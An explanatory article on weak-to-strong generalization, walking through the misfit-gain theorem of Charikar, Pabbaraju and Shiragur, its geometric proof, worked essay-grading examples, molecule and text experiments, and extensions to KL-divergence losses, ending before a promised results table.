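# Chirag Pabbaraju on misfit and gain in weak-to-strong generalization

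## Who is Chirag Pabbaraju, and what does the misfit theorem say?

Chirag Pabbaraju is a learning theorist at Stanford University and a coauthor of two papers on weak-to-strong generalization. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong AI model trains only on a weaker model's answers but becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The effect matters because people increasingly have to train and correct AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and a weak model labeling data for a strong one is a small-scale stand-in for that situation. In 2024, Pabbaraju and two coauthors proved that, under stated assumptions, the strong model improves on the weak one by at least the misfit, their term for how much the strong model disagrees with the weak model's labels.

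Pabbaraju is a fifth-year PhD student in Stanford's computer science theory group, advised by Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant, according to a homepage last updated in July 2026 or later. Most of the research is pure learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. Part of it concerns list learning, where an algorithm may answer with a short list of labels and is right if the true label is on the list. Another part concerns language generation in the limit, where an algorithm receives strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. A solo paper on multiclass learning won an Outstanding Paper Award at the conference ALT in 2024. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proved a conjecture open since 2014, and its November version still lists the Stanford affiliation. Two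 of the 34 papers on the homepage are about weak-to-strong generalization. Both have coauthors, so the views on AI supervision in them are joint ones.

### The experiment behind the theorem

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on what the company called superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. They had no such systems to test, so they used a small model in place of the human. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) starts from this experiment and describes its steps. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a small language model of GPT-2's class on correct answers to a task, which means they trained an already pretrained model further on that task. The small model then labelled data, making some mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4, a far stronger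 model, on those labels alone and scored both models against the correct answers.

GPT-4 outperformed the small model on a variety of tasks, even though its training rewarded only matching the small model's labels, mistakes included. It did not fully reach the accuracy it achieved when trained on correct answers. Charikar and colleagues report that Burns and colleagues also found that the strong model's improvement grew with its disagreement with the weak model. The 2024 paper turns this last finding into a theorem.

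Researchers had already seen models sometimes outperform their teachers in knowledge distillation, where one model (typically small) trains on the outputs of another (typically large). Existing theory covered specialized settings. In one, the trained model also had true labels. In another, the analysis needed a structural assumption about the data and an extra training term that rewards consistent answers. Charikar and colleagues wanted a theory that used only weak labels and no extra training term.

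### The setting

Charikar and colleagues attribute the difference between a weak and a strong model to their representations, meaning the features that a pretrained model computes from an input. They compare this to learning Italian. For someone who speaks French and Spanish, Italian is a fairly simple combination of familiar grammar, vocabulary and sounds, while someone who speaks only English has less to combine. Similarly, a task that is hard with a poor representation can be simple with a good one.

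In the formal setting, inputs x come from a probability distribution, and each input has a true numerical answer T(x), such as the solubility of a molecule. Pretraining has given the weak and strong models each its own representation, which stays fixed. Further training changes only the head, a small final layer that turns the representation into an answer.

Training the weak model's head on true answers produces a function W(x). The weak model then labels the inputs for the strong model. The strong model's training doesn't use T. It picks, from a class F of heads, the one that brings the model's outputs as close as possible to W's labels, and the result is a function S(x).

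Closeness means average squared difference. For two functions f and g, write

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²],

where E is the average over the distribution of inputs. Three such quantities matter. The weak model's error is d(W, T), the trained strong model's error is d(S, T), and the misfit is d(S, W). The gain is the weak error minus the strong error, d(W, T) − d(S, T).

Much of the interest in the misfit comes from the fact that it can be estimated without knowing the correct answers. Anyone who has run the training can do this by comparing the strong model's outputs with the weak labels. Measuring the two errors, and therefore the gain, requires the correct answers, which a supervisor of a more capable system may not have.

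### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper states that

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W).

The strong model's error is at most the weak model's error minus the misfit. Equivalently, the gain is at least the misfit. The strong model therefore never does worse than its supervisor, and it does strictly better whenever it doesn't reproduce the weak labels exactly. A training loss that stays above zero is normally a bad sign, but here it is a lower bound on the improvement.

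The theorem covers numerical prediction under squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the idea to classification and other losses in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*.

The theorem requires three conditions. The first is that F is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The individual functions in F can have any shape. Training only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network, a common way to adapt a pretrained model, satisfies this condition because a weighted average of linear functions is linear. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning that also changes the inner layers, because the functions a network can compute as its inner weights vary do not generally form a convex set.

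The second condition, realizability, is the most demanding of the three. It requires that some head in F, applied to the strong model's representation, computes the truth T exactly. This assumes that pretraining has already supplied everything the task needs, in a form that a simple head can extract. It cannot be confirmed from weak labels alone, and the guarantee can fail when it is false.

The third is exact minimization, meaning that S must be the best fit to the weak labels over the entire distribution of inputs. Real training uses a finite sample and an optimizer that may stop before it reaches the minimum.

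The theorem assumes nothing about the weak model W, which can be any function of the input. Its head need not belong to F, its training may have gone badly, and it may even be the larger of the two models. This generality makes the result relevant to human supervisors, whose judgments follow no known formula. It also limits how useful the guarantee is, because the inequality holds even when the supervisor is very poor, and a strong model with somewhat lower error than such a supervisor may still be very poor.

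### The proof

The argument is geometric. Each function is treated as a point in space, and d(f, g) is the squared distance between the points f and g. V is the set of all functions that the strong model can compute, one for each head in F.

V is convex because F is. If two members of V use the heads f and g, then averaging their outputs gives the same result as applying the average of f and g to the same features, and that average is in F. This step requires a fixed representation, because if the two functions used different features, there might be no single head that reproduces their average.

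Training picks S, the member of V closest to W, so S is the projection of W onto the convex set V. Realizability means that T is also in V, while W is usually outside it.

Now consider the angle at S in the triangle with corners W, S and T. Suppose it were less than 90 degrees. Then a small step from S toward T would bring us closer to W. That step would stay inside V, since V is convex and contains both ends of the segment. But S is already the closest point to W in V, so no such step can exist. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. With a right angle, Pythagoras gives the squared long side as the sum of the squares of the other two, and with a wider angle the long side is longer still:

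d(W, T) ≥ d(S, T) + d(S, W).

This is the theorem with its terms rearranged.

The algebra is short. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the function S + λ(T − S) lies on the segment from S to T, so it belongs to V and cannot be closer to W than S is. Its squared distance to W is

d(S, W) + 2λ E[(T − S)(S − W)] + λ² d(S, T),

and this has to be at least d(S, W). Subtract d(S, W), divide by λ, and let λ shrink to zero. What remains is

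E[(T − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0.

Next write T − W as (T − S) + (S − W) and expand the square:

d(W, T) = d(S, T) + d(S, W) + 2 E[(T − S)(S − W)].

The gain equals the misfit plus 2 E[(T − S)(S − W)]. The last term is not negative, so dropping it gives the theorem's inequality, that the gain is at least the misfit.

The proof uses only known mathematics. Charikar and colleagues take the Pythagorean inequality for projections from a textbook on convex optimization. Their contribution is to observe that fitting a head to weak labels is a projection, and that the misfit is the projection distance.

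### What the strong model drops and what it inherits

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the task is to grade essays, where u measures the quality of an essay's argument and v measures its length, both relative to the average essay. The two features are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so E[u²] = E[v²] = 1 and E[uv] = 0. The true grade is 2u. The weak model's grade is 3u + 2v, which exaggerates differences in quality and wrongly rewards length. The strong model's representation contains u but not v, so it can compute only multiples of u.

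The weak model's mistake is (3u + 2v) − 2u = u + 2v, and its error is the mean square of that, 1 + 4 = 5. If the strong model outputs cu for some number c, its average squared difference from the weak labels is (c − 3)² + 4. This is smallest when c = 3, so the strong model learns 3u and the misfit is 4. The strong model's mistake is then 3u − 2u = u, so its error is 1. By the theorem, its error can be at most 5 − 4 = 1, so in this example it equals the bound.

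The strong model could not express one part of the weak model's mistake, the reward for length, so training dropped it. This dropped part is the misfit. Training copied the other part, the exaggeration of quality, because the strong model could express it. Charikar and colleagues describe the misfit as the erroneous knowledge that the strong model does not obtain from the weak one. That description fits, but the misfit gives no information about the erroneous knowledge that the strong model does obtain.

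A weak model that grades essays as 4u + v has the same error as the previous one, 4 + 1 = 5. But the strong model now learns 4u, so the misfit is only 1 and the strong error is 4. When two supervisors are equally accurate, the better one makes mistakes that the strong model cannot imitate. Charikar and colleagues draw the same conclusion when they raise the "perhaps counterintuitive" question of how to obtain weak models that produce a large misfit.

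A richer strong model can eliminate the gain. Suppose its representation contained v as well as u, with a linear head over both. It could then copy the supervisor's 3u + 2v perfectly, so the misfit and the gain would both be 0, and the model would keep the supervisor's full error of 5. The theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee no improvement. For this result, then, a strong model must be able to express the truth but unable to express at least some of the supervisor's mistakes. Capacity alone does not ensure this, and one can reasonably doubt whether a large language model really lacks a feature as simple as length. The theorem gives the size of the gain once the misfit is known, but it does not explain why a large pretrained model should misfit its supervisor.

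### When the gain equals the misfit, and when the theorem breaks

The gain and the misfit were both 4 in the essay example, and they are equal for every linear class that satisfies the conditions. When V is linear, it contains all multiples and sums of its members, so the strong model could move from S toward T or in exactly the opposite direction without leaving V. Neither move can bring it closer to W, so the angle at S must be 90 degrees. The extra term is then zero, and the inequality becomes an equality. As expected, the regression experiments in the 2024 paper, which train linear heads, show gains close to the misfit.

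The gain can exceed the misfit when the class has a boundary. Suppose the strong model can compute only multiples of u from 0 to 1, the truth is 0, and the weak labels are 3u. The weak error is 9. The closest the strong model can get to 3u is u, so the misfit is (3 − 1)² = 4 and the strong error is 1. The gain is 8, twice the misfit. Without the limit on the class, the strong model would have copied the weak model's mistake in full.

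The result can fail without convexity. For example, if the class has only two members, 0 and 3u, the truth is 0 and the weak labels are 2u, then the weak error is 4. The strong model picks 3u because it is closer to the labels (a squared distance of 1, against 4 for 0), and its error is 9, more than double the weak model's. If we add the weighted averages of 0 and 3u, so that the class contains every point between them, the strong model copies 2u exactly and has the same error as the weak model, as the theorem requires.

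Exact minimization matters because poor training also produces misfit. In the essay grader example with labels 3u + 2v, if the optimizer stops too early, at 5u, the average squared difference from the labels is 4 + 4 = 8, twice the earlier value, yet the strong model's error rises to 9. The inequality would then give an error of at most 5 − 8 = −3, which is impossible. Only the disagreement that remains after the best possible fit is evidence of improvement. Real training never reaches that fit exactly, and real representations seldom contain the truth exactly, so Charikar and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows small departures from both conditions by adding error terms.

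## Do experiments match the theorem, and can misfit pick the best weak supervisor?

In the regression experiments of Charikar and colleagues, the gain matches the misfit closely on synthetic tasks and less closely on real data. They also propose a rule that uses the misfit to choose among weak supervisors. The rule chose well on two of three datasets, but it needs true labels, and anyone who has them can measure each strong model's error directly.

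### Theorem 2: the inequality with error terms

Theorem 2 drops two of Theorem 1's conditions, realizability and exact minimization. Let ε be the squared distance from the truth T to the nearest function that the strong model can compute, and let S now be the best fit to n weakly labeled examples. If all outputs stay within a fixed range, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d(S, T) ≤ d(W, T) − d(S, W) + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)),

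where C measures the complexity of the class of heads and O(·) means "at most a constant times". This is the old inequality plus one error term for the imperfect representation and two for the finite sample.

The √ε comes from a detour in the proof. Let T′ be the function in the strong model's class that is nearest to T. Theorem 1 holds with T′ in place of T, and what remains is to get back from T′ to T. The triangle inequality does this, but it applies to the root-mean-square distance √d and not to d itself:

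√d(S, T) ≤ √d(S, T′) + √ε.

Squaring both sides produces the cross term 2√(ε · d(S, T′)), which is of order √ε. The same step for W adds another term of that order.

The fourth root arises in a similar way. A standard sampling argument shows that the misfit of the head trained on n examples exceeds the smallest possible misfit by at most an amount of order 1/√n. By the Pythagorean inequality, the squared distance between the trained function and the ideal best fit is then also at most of order 1/√n. Bounding the distance from the truth takes one more square root, which gives n^(−1/4). This term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many examples.

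The essay grader from the previous section shows that the gain can fall short of the misfit by an amount proportional to √ε. Suppose length deserves some credit, and the true grade is 2u + bv. The strong model still computes only multiples of u, so ε = b². It again learns 3u from the labels 3u + 2v, with a misfit of 4. The weak error is now 1 + (2 − b)² and the strong error is 1 + b², so the gain is 4 − 4b, which is the misfit minus 4√ε for positive b. With b = 0.1, ε is only 0.01, but the gain falls short of the misfit by 0.4, or forty times ε. If b is negative, so that long essays deserve lower grades, the gain exceeds the misfit.

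Nobody can compute a numerical bound from Theorem 2 for a real model, because the constants are unspecified and ε is unknown. Only experiments can show how large the error terms are.

### Synthetic tasks

Charikar and colleagues first built tasks whose true answers they controlled. A 5-layer network with random weights turned 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each task was a random linear function of those features. They pretrained a 2-layer network (the weak model) and an 8-layer network (the strong model) on 10 such tasks with 2,000 examples each, then froze both representations.

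They then drew 100 new tasks. For each one, they trained a linear head on the weak representation with 2,000 correctly labeled examples, used the resulting model to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and trained a linear head on the strong representation with those labels. They estimated the weak error, the strong error and the misfit on another 2,000 fresh inputs.

In one variant, the strong model received the 16 true features, so realizability held exactly. In the other, both representations were noisy copies of the target network, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the strong model's weights and 0.05 on the weak model's.

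In all three versions the gain was almost equal to the misfit, and both reached about 0.3. For the version with true features, this is little more than a check of the code, since gain and misfit must be equal for linear heads when realizability holds. The other two versions are more informative, because ε was not zero and the error terms were still small. But the conditions were favorable, since the new tasks came from the same family as the pretraining tasks. All the synthetic runs also used a single random seed.

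Charikar and colleagues also tried heads that break the convexity condition, passing the linear head's output through a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid). The average of two sigmoid curves is generally not a sigmoid of a linear function, so the class is no longer convex and neither theorem applies. The gain still matched the misfit in all three cases, without the kind of failure seen with the two-member class in the previous section. A plausible reason is that a smooth class is almost flat near the best fit, which is where the geometry of the proof matters.

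### Molecules and text

For their tests on real data, Charikar and colleagues predicted physical properties of molecules. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer that its developers had pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The weak models were 2-layer transformers of eight widths, from 8 to 96, pretrained for 2 epochs. Each model got a linear head for each of three datasets: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy change when a molecule enters water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat).

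In the plots, the gain again follows the misfit, and Charikar and colleagues call the match accurate. The tables for their selection rule allow a closer check. Each row lists the weak error minus the misfit, then the strong model's true error. The second number minus the first is the misfit minus the gain. The gain is smaller than the misfit in all 24 rows, one for each weak model on each dataset. The shortfall is 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop, where the strong models' errors are a little over 1. It is 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL, about as large as the errors themselves, and 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. The FreeSolv plot's axes run to 200, so a shortfall of 5 is almost invisible there.

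Theorem 1's inequality therefore fails in every row, while Theorem 2 allows for the shortfall. The true function may lie outside the class of linear heads on MolBERT, or the heads may have fitted quirks of a small sample, which raises the misfit without reducing the error. The published numbers are not enough to tell these two causes apart.

The text experiments also show a looser match than the synthetic ones. In one, models scored essays by English learners from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as grammar and cohesion. The strong model was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the weak models were 16 BERT models, most of them smaller. The gain rose with the misfit, but judging by the plots' axes, the largest gains were only about half to two-thirds of the largest misfits.

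In the other text task, French language models scored reviews of public services from 0 to 4. Gain and misfit both run up to about 70. If these are squared score points, the worst weak models missed by more than 8 points on a scale that spans only 4, and always answering 2 would have been far more accurate. With labels this bad, gain and misfit match almost automatically. A weak model very far from the truth is about equally far from a trained strong model that is fairly close to the truth, so misfit and gain are both roughly equal to the weak model's error. The result shows that the strong model did not copy wildly wrong labels, but it is weak evidence for the precise relation between misfit and gain.

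### When misfit measures loss

Charikar and colleagues then swapped the roles in the synthetic experiments, so that the 8-layer network supervised the 2-layer one. The plot became a mirror image, with the "gain" falling to about −0.7 as misfit rose to about 0.7. Swapping the two noise levels had the same effect.

To see why, let b = 2 in the essay grader example, so that the true grade is 2u + 2v and the supervisor is right to reward length. The supervisor's labels, 3u + 2v, have an error of 1. The other model still cannot express length, so it learns 3u and has an error of 5. The misfit is still 4, but it now measures correct knowledge that training failed to pass on, and the gain is −4. Only the true grade has changed, not the labels or the trained model, so we cannot tell from the misfit alone whether training helped or hurt.

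Model size doesn't determine which model is stronger either. In another run, the 2-layer network again supervised the 8-layer one, but pretraining used only 1,250 examples (5 tasks with 250 each) instead of 20,000. The 8-layer network now did worse than its supervisor, and the gap grew with the misfit. Charikar and colleagues explain that the simpler network learns the better representation when pretraining data is scarce. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation rather than its expressive power. This makes the theory more accurate but harder to apply, because anyone who wants to interpret misfit as improvement must first know which model has the better representation for the task.

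### Choosing among weak supervisors

Suppose a developer has trained a copy of the strong model on the labels from each of several weak models. Theorem 1 bounds each copy's error by its weak model's error minus the misfit. Charikar and colleagues suggest deploying the copy with the smallest bound, and they tested this rule on the molecule data. The table shows the strong models' true errors, averaged over three splits of each dataset into training and test data. The last two columns are comparisons calculated from the published results.

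| Dataset | Rule's choice | Best available | Always using the width-96 weak model | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.071 (width 96) | 1.071 (width 96) | 1.071 | 1.152 |
| ESOL | 1.391 (width 96) | 1.391 (width 96) | 1.391 | 2.050 |
| FreeSolv | 4.997 (width 32) | 3.840 (width 64) | 4.783 | 6.506 |

The rule found the best strong model on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv its choice had an error 30% above the best model's, though well below the average. So the bound does help in choosing a supervisor.

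But it isn't clear that misfit improves on simpler methods. Always taking the widest weak model would have given the same result on two datasets and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, where the difference of 0.21 is well within the noise (the standard deviation across splits is 2.28 for width 96). The tables do not list weak error separately, so a reader cannot test another natural baseline, taking the most accurate weak model.

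The numbers also fail as upper bounds. Four of the eight ESOL values are negative, and a mean squared error cannot be negative. For width 96, the bound is −0.89 and the true error is 1.39. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the negative values point to non-negligible error terms. The bounds also misrank the weak models on ESOL, where the width-24 model has the worst bound but produced the fourth-best strong model.

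Large error terms can systematically mislead the rule, because anything that inflates the misfit makes a strong model look better. The essay grader whose optimizer stopped too early had a bound of −3, compared with 1 for the properly trained one, so the rule would choose the worse model. On FreeSolv, the rule also chose the only weak model with a negative bound.

A more basic problem is that the rule requires each weak model's error, which can only be measured with true labels. Anyone who has those labels can test every strong model directly and pick the best. The rule would be useful only if the weak models' errors were already known and the labeled data were no longer available.

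Ignoring the weak error and choosing the supervisor with the largest misfit does not work. When the true grade is 2u, a supervisor that grades essays as 3u + 2v gives a misfit of 4 and a strong error of 1, while one that grades them as 4u + 10v gives a misfit of 100 and a strong error of 4. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove more generally that unlabeled data alone cannot identify the best supervisor.

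Prediction without labels may still be possible when more is known about how the weak models learned. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reused the molecule setup with 150 weak models that varied in width and length of pretraining. They measured the overlap between what the weak model's main features cannot express and what the strong model's main features can. The strong model copies the weak model's mistakes in this overlap, so a larger overlap should mean a larger error. On all three datasets, the overlap correlated strongly with the strong model's error and was a finer guide to it than the weak model's size, the comparison missing from the 2024 tables. Xue and colleagues found the same correlation with language models on text tasks, including when they fine-tuned the whole strong model. Their measure requires access to both models'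 internal features and a choice of two tuning constants. It predicts which supervisors will lead to lower error, but not how large that error will be.

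## Does the result hold for classification and other losses?

The misfit theorem extends to classification, but its guarantee applies to a training objective that reverses the standard one. The 2024 theorem didn't cover classification because its proof uses squared distance to measure closeness. Classifiers output probabilities and are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong answers and isn't a squared distance. This left a large gap, since classification was a main subject of the OpenAI experiment. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to a wider family of losses that satisfy their own version of the Pythagorean theorem.

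### Bregman divergences

Take a smooth function ψ whose graph curves upward everywhere. Its Bregman divergence is

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b),

which is the height of the graph at a above the tangent line drawn at b. It is never negative, and it is zero only when a = b. If ψ(a) = a², the formula gives (a − b)², so squared error belongs to the family. If ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it gives the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

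KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Unlike squared distance, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(0.9 ‖ 0.5) is 0.368, for example, while KL(0.5 ‖ 0.9) is 0.511.

For functions, let D(f, g) be the average divergence over inputs. As before, V is the convex set of functions that the strong model can compute, and it contains the truth T. Let S be the member of V that makes D(S, W) smallest. The generalized Pythagorean inequality, a known result, is

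D(T, W) ≥ D(T, S) + D(S, W).

Moving one term across gives the new misfit-gain inequality:

D(T, W) − D(T, S) ≥ D(S, W).

The proof closely follows the old one. Expanding the definitions gives

D(T, W) = D(T, S) + D(S, W) + E[(T − S)(ψ′(S) − ψ′(W))].

The last term is the rate at which the divergence from W changes as S moves toward T. In the 2024 proof, this term was 2 E[(T − S)(S − W)]. It cannot be negative in either proof, because S is the closest member of V to W.

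Mulgund and Pabbaraju still assume convexity and realizability, and they add a mild technical condition that KL divergence satisfies. They allow training to stop slightly short of the minimum, which adds a small error term. Their theorem gives no formula for how close to the minimum training must get.

### The reversed objective

In a yes-or-no task, T(x) is the probability that the correct answer for input x is yes. The cross-entropy of a model S against the truth is

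CE(T, S) = KL(T ‖ S) + H(T),

with both divergence and entropy averaged over inputs. The entropy H(T) measures the uncertainty in the true answers. It depends only on the task, so it cancels when we subtract the strong model's loss from the weak model's. A gain in KL divergence is therefore an equal gain in cross-entropy.

The new theorem requires the strong model S to minimize the misfit KL(S ‖ W), with the strong model's output first. Standard training instead minimizes CE(W, S), which is equivalent to minimizing KL(W ‖ S), with the order reversed.

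An example with one input illustrates the inequality. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, the weak label is 0.4, and the strong model can output anything from 0.6 to 0.9. Trained on the weak label, it outputs 0.6, the closest value available. The divergence from the truth falls from KL(0.8 ‖ 0.4) = 0.335 to KL(0.8 ‖ 0.6) = 0.092, a gain of 0.243. The misfit, KL(0.6 ‖ 0.4), is 0.081. The gain is three times the misfit because 0.6 is at the edge of the strong model's range, which makes the last term of the expansion positive.

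Standard training would also pick 0.6 here, but its misfit can overstate the gain. Suppose the truth is 0.9, the weak label is 0.5, and the strong model can output anything from 0.9 to 0.95. It outputs 0.9, the true value. The gain and the reversed misfit are both 0.368, but the standard misfit is 0.511. With many inputs, the two objectives can also select different strong models because they weight the inputs differently.

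Standard training does keep a weaker guarantee. Under the same two conditions, the strong model cannot end up worse than the weak one. If S minimizes KL(W ‖ S) over V, then a small step toward T cannot help, and this implies

E[Σ W·T/S] ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each letter stands for the probability that function gives to the answer. Since the logarithm is concave, the gain satisfies

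E[Σ T log(S/W)] ≥ −log E[Σ T·W/S] ≥ 0.

So reversing the objective isn't necessary to rule out harm. What it adds is a lower bound on the size of the gain.

### Why logistic heads need a remedy

Most classifiers end in a logistic head, which computes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a probability with the S-shaped sigmoid function. These heads, like the sigmoid heads in the 2024 experiments, do not form a convex class. If one head's probability rises from near 0 to near 1 around a feature value of −5, and another's rises the same way around 5, their average rises to one half, levels off, then rises again, which no single sigmoid does.

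Mulgund and Pabbaraju remedy this by enlarging the class. The strong model trains k logistic heads on the same representation and outputs a weighted average of their k probabilities, with the weights also learned. Representing every possible average exactly could take one more head than there are possible inputs. They therefore fix k and prove, for two classes,

CE(T, S) ≤ CE(T, W) − KL(S ‖ W) + O(1/√k).

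With c classes, the error term is of order √(c/k).

The proof treats an average of many heads as a probability distribution over them, draws k heads at random from it, and averages those equally. The expected increase in the training objective is at most of order c/k, so at least one set of k heads increases it by no more than that. As in Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper, converting a small excess in the objective into a bound on the change in the true error introduces a square root.

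The proof also requires the heads' probabilities to stay away from zero, which a penalty on large weights can enforce. The constant in the error term grows quickly as those probabilities shrink. If they can go as low as 0.01, the main error term for two classes and k = 100 is about 71, whereas always answering 50% has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at that k. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge that their experimental results are much tighter than the theorem suggests. Based on numerical calculations, they expect a smaller constant, but it would still give an error term of about 7.

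The remedy is also harder to optimize. Fitting one logistic head with standard cross-entropy is a convex problem, so an optimizer can reliably find the minimum, but the reversed objective with k heads is not convex, and an optimizer may miss the minimum that the theorem assumes.

### Tests on synthetic data, text and images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first adapted the 2024 synthetic tasks to classification, with k = 100 heads and 2, 10, 50 or 100 classes. The gain roughly equaled the misfit, with more scatter at 100 classes.

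They then tested the result on four text datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension) and Amazon Polarity (positive or negative product reviews). The smallest GPT-2 model supervised GPT-2 medium, large and XL. They trained the weak model's head on half of the training data, using true labels, and then used the weak model to label the other half for the strong models. For each strong model, they trained 100 heads from 10 random starting points.

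Every strong model had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, the misfit rose and the test loss fell as the strong model grew. The image experiments showed the same pattern when AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

These trends come from only three strong models per text dataset and two per image dataset. Larger models may also have better representations, which would lower the loss whether or not misfit is informative. Comparing the size of the gain with the misfit is a sharper test, and on real data the gain was consistently smaller.

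Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the shortfall to failed realizability. Even strong models trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a question with a definite answer has a true probability of 0 or 1, which a logistic head can't output exactly. To isolate this cause, they measured both models' losses against the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, instead of against the truth. The gain then matched the misfit more closely. This supports their explanation, but using that model's predictions as the target makes realizability true by construction and requires true labels.

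As the number of heads, k, rose from 1 to 100, the difference between misfit and gain shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, with diminishing returns. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many for the effect to show, since the ratio of classes to heads, c/k, is still 10 at k = 100.

All of these guarantees concern loss, not accuracy, and a model can have lower loss than another but also lower accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to three questions is yes, and the weak model gives yes probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. It gets two right, with an average loss of 1.98. A strong model that outputs 0.49 each time gets none right, but its loss is only 0.71. In the experiments, accuracy mostly improved along with loss. It never fell with model size on SciQ, CosmosQA or Amazon Polarity, and it rose on both image datasets. But accuracies on the text tasks were lower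 than those of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute the gap partly to that difference and partly to their harder, non-convex objective. On ImageNet, however, ViT-B/8 beat the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models.

### Averaging over random teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that real classifiers violate convexity, and that assuming realizability leaves unexplained why a larger strong model should help. They also want an explicit formula for the error term. Their inequality needs neither assumption. It treats both models as random, since training data and starting weights vary from run to run, and it averages over runs. For squared error it is

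E d(S, T) ≤ E d(W, T) − E d(S, W) + 2 √(E d(S, T)) · √(E d(S, M)).

The last term is the residual, and M is what Xu and colleagues call the posterior mean teacher. Imagine repeating the whole process many times and collecting the runs that ended with the same strong model. The weak models in those runs may differ, and M is the average of their predictions. (For KL divergence, the averaging uses log-probabilities.)

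If the strong model equals M, the residual is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The misfit is then the variance of the weak models around their average. The strong model therefore improves by canceling noise that differs between weak models, but it keeps any mistake they all share.

Without the assumptions, the residual can be as large as the misfit. With a single fixed weak model, M is W, and the residual becomes 2√(d(S, T) · d(S, W)). The inequality then follows from the triangle inequality alone and holds for any three functions, trained or not. Take the essay grader from the first section, with a weak error of 5, a misfit of 4 and a strong error of 1. The residual is 2√(1 · 4) = 4, so the new bound on the strong error is 5 − 4 + 4 = 5, while the 2024 theorem gives 1. Nobody can calculate the residual from weak labels, because it also contains the strong model's true error.

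Xu and colleagues prove that the residual goes to zero in one setting, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), as the input dimension and the strong model's relative width grow. The weak model's weights are random with variance B, the number of weak labels is a fraction γ < 1 of the input dimension, and the gain approaches B(1 − γ). The labels determine the weak model's weights only in some directions, and the strong model doesn't copy the rest. But the setting is extreme, because the average weak model's predictions shrink to zero in this limit. The labels are then almost pure noise, and a model that always answered 0 would beat the strong model.

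Their language-model experiments support part of this account. On Amazon Polarity, strong models trained on the combined labels of several weak models had lower test loss than those trained on one weak model's labels. But most of the strong models' loss was bias, the part that remains after averaging predictions across runs, and increasing model size mainly reduced this bias. A strong model that exactly matched its posterior mean teacher would have the same bias as the weak models, so canceling noise cannot be the whole explanation.

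### Standard and reversed training in practice

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same KL inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* and argued that the reversed objective, KL(S ‖ W), suits weak supervision better. KL(W ‖ S) penalizes the strong model for giving little probability to any answer that has substantial probability under the weak model, so the strong model has to cover the weak model's doubtful alternatives too. With KL(S ‖ W), the strong model can concentrate on the weak model's main answer, because the penalty is for favoring answers that are unlikely under the weak model.

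Yao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. They used six pairs of models on each of two datasets, CAI-Harmless (harmlessness) and HH-RLHF (helpfulness). Reversed KL gave higher accuracy than standard KL in all 12 settings. It was also more accurate under moderate noise. When they flipped 30% of the weak labels for one pair, accuracy was 90.0% with reversed KL and 81.7% with standard KL. When they flipped 50%, reversed KL was less accurate, at 45.4% compared with 54.0%. They ran each of these noise tests only once.

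Another paper by Yao, Yang and colleagues, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), bounds the gain from above by a constant times the square root of KL(W ‖ S). A strong model that copies its weak labels perfectly therefore gains nothing, in line with the misfit theorem. The bound is very loose for larger misfits, because even the improved constant in their paper on reversed KL is about 1,400 for the smallest probability in their experiments, 0.001.

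Reversed cross-entropy differs from reversed KL because it adds the strong model's own entropy, which training can change. Minimizing it pushes the strong model to put all its probability on the weak model's top answer, so a weak label of 0.51 becomes a target of 1. This preserves the signal in low-confidence labels but discards the information that the weak model was unsure.

Xu and colleagues therefore combined the two directions. One method uses reversed cross-entropy for the labels the weak model is least confident in and standard cross-entropy for the rest. The other trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. The table shows some of their results as test accuracy in percent.

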